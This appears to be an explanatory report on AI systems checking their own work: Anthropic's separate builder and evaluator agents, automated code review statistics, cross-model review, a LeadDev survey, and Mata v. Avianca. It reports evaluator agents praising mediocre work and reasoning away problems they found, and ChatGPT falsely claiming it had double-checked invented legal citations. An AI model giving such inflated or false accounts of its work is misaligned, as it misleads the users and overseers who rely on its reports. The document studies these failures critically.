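### Separate agents for building and evaluating at Anthropic

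In a 2026 post about getting Claude to build whole applications, an Anthropic engineer reports that agents grading their own work praised it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether a page looks good.

The engineer therefore gave the two jobs to separate Claude agents. The evaluator was still lenient. In early runs, it found real problems, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. But the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. The engineer did this by reading the evaluator's logs, looking for judgements that seemed wrong, and rewriting its instructions. It took several rounds to get reasonable grades.

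The evaluator opened the application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would, rather than only rereading the code. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on what would count as finished, and one stage had 27 criteria. If the work fell below the minimum on any part of the grading, the builder had to try again. The evaluator therefore had a separate role, fresh evidence and a definite list to check, and we can't tell from the post how much each contributed.

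In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built a program for making video games, once alone and once in a system that included a separate planning agent and an evaluator. The version it built alone looked plausible, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a game that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The improvement can't all be attributed to the evaluator, because the planning agent had also expanded the one-sentence request into a list of 16 features. The comparison covers a single request, and the person who judged the results had built the system.

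Part of the improvement in design came from better instructions. The builder and the evaluator both received the grading criteria, and the first drafts were noticeably better than drafts written without the criteria, even before the evaluator gave any feedback. Clearer instructions also explained Self-Refine's gain on the concepts task. Further rounds of feedback generally improved the designs, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

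The evaluator became less useful when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could do many tasks reliably alone. On those tasks the evaluator only added cost, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the recording button didn't record anything. The engineer concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for when the current model can't do a task reliably alone. This is consistent with the theory of break-even points, although the post doesn't measure repair or damage rates.

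### Review of Anthropic's own code

Anthropic also sells a code reviewer, which it runs on nearly all of its own pull requests. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using it. A review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average.

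Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate could be higher because an engineer who disagrees with a finding may ignore it without marking it. If 200 of 1,000 findings were wrong and engineers marked only eight of them, the reported rate would be 0.8%. The rise to 54% has a similar limitation, since it counts comments, not the bugs that would otherwise have reached users.

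Past failures are a better test of what a reviewer misses. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic ran its reviewer on earlier changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. These bugs were found because something broke, so the list doesn't depend on what an earlier reviewer noticed. They had also escaped whatever checks were in place at the time, so they are probably harder to catch than average.

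The analysis doesn't include the number of false alarms that came with those catches, or show whether anyone would have acted on the warnings. It is also mostly evidence about Claude reviewing other people's code, since Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own work.

Claude's review of its own code is more common on the team that develops Claude Code, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the process. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session before anyone opens a pull request. More agents then look for bugs, and others vote on each finding. A separate security review follows, and a classifier decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people.

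From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the total number of reversals may still have grown. For example, if the team had to undo 50 of 1,000 pull requests before and 60 of 2,000 afterwards, the share would have fallen by 40% while the number rose by 20%.

The team had no comparison group, so better models or smaller changes could also explain the improvement. The team can also switch off a faulty feature or fix it with another change, and neither would necessarily count as a reversal. The figures therefore describe how the whole process performed and don't isolate the effect of fresh-session review.

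Repeated review can also become excessive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. According to a blog post by a developer called paddo, the team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns past incidents into tests, and keeps a change to the reviewer only if it improves the reviewer's score on those tests.

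*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, a language-model code reviewer that Google deployed to tens of thousands of its developers. AutoCommenter checked whether code followed recommended practices, so its results provide little evidence about whether a model can find bugs in its own programs.

### Another company's model after Claude

In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that all of the Claude Code team's model reviewers are Claude and may share the same blind spots. In paddo's own projects, Claude reviews a change first, followed by Codex, Grok or Gemini. Claude then checks the second model's findings and discards those it considers false.

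Over about five weeks, 51 of these second reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 of them at least one confirmed bug was serious. For example, Codex and Grok separately found that a program counted a refund twice if the payment service took too long to respond. Claude rejected about a quarter of the second models' findings.

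Claude's confirmations suggest that it often knew enough to recognise a bug once another model had pointed it out, so missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain many of these failures. However, Claude may have agreed too readily. A small model also extracted the counts from the logs, and paddo reports only spot-checking them.

The records include no matching set of second reviews by Claude, so they can't show that a different model was necessary. Another Claude session might have found some of the same bugs. Song's experiment also left it unclear whether mixing models helps in itself.

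There are other reasons for caution, most of which paddo points out. Claude reviewed the code at only medium effort, and some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs may have been new. The 29 reviews with serious findings covered only about 10 changes, and 12 of those reviews were of one large pull request. The logs are good evidence that a change can pass Claude's review with serious bugs still in it, but they can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

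### The LeadDev survey

Self-review of code appears to be common. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*, and 325 completed the survey. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote.

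In the same survey, though, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. But this human check is often shallow. When reviewing AI-generated code, 58% said they understand its purpose but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

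The answers also don't measure how well self-review works. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, and 24% said they track no measures of code review. Most respondents could therefore have had little more than an impression of whether their agents caught their own mistakes. The 47% could also cover very different practices, from an agent rereading its work in the same conversation to a new session with its own instructions.

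CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that review is a bottleneck and that coding agents need an outside check. The answers may still be accurate, but the sponsorship is a reason to look closely at how LeadDev chose the respondents and worded the questions. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points on the 47%. If people interested in AI review were more likely to respond, the true figure could differ from 47% by much more.

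### A chatbot confirms its own citations

Mata v. Avianca, a federal case in New York, shows what can happen when someone trusts a self-audit of facts. Roberto Mata sued the airline, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a response that cited several court decisions that did not exist. The lawyers explained how this happened in sworn statements, and Judge P. Kevin Castel did so in his opinion of June 2023.

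One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported Mata's position, and it had invented them. When Schwartz asked whether one of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. When he asked for the source, it apologised for the confusion, claimed to have double-checked, and said the case was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It gave the same assurance about the other cases.

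Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find the decisions that Mata's lawyers had cited. When Judge Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies, they filed text that ChatGPT had generated. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for the invented citations and partly because the lawyers continued to stand by the cases after the court questioned them.

The version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used couldn't search legal databases, so its "double-check" gave him only more text from the same model. The records don't show why it confirmed the cases. It may have been unable to tell that they were false, or it may have been staying consistent with its earlier answers. Asking about the same citations in a fresh session could have helped show which, but the court had no reason to investigate that.

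A single case can't show how often chatbots confirm their own inventions either. This one became public because the self-audit failed and the lawyers relied on it. If ChatGPT had identified the cases as invented, Schwartz would presumably have left them out, and there would be no court record of the exchange. A chatbot with web search might do better today if it looks up the cases. Schwartz could have avoided the problem by searching for them himself, which is how Avianca's lawyers discovered that something was wrong.
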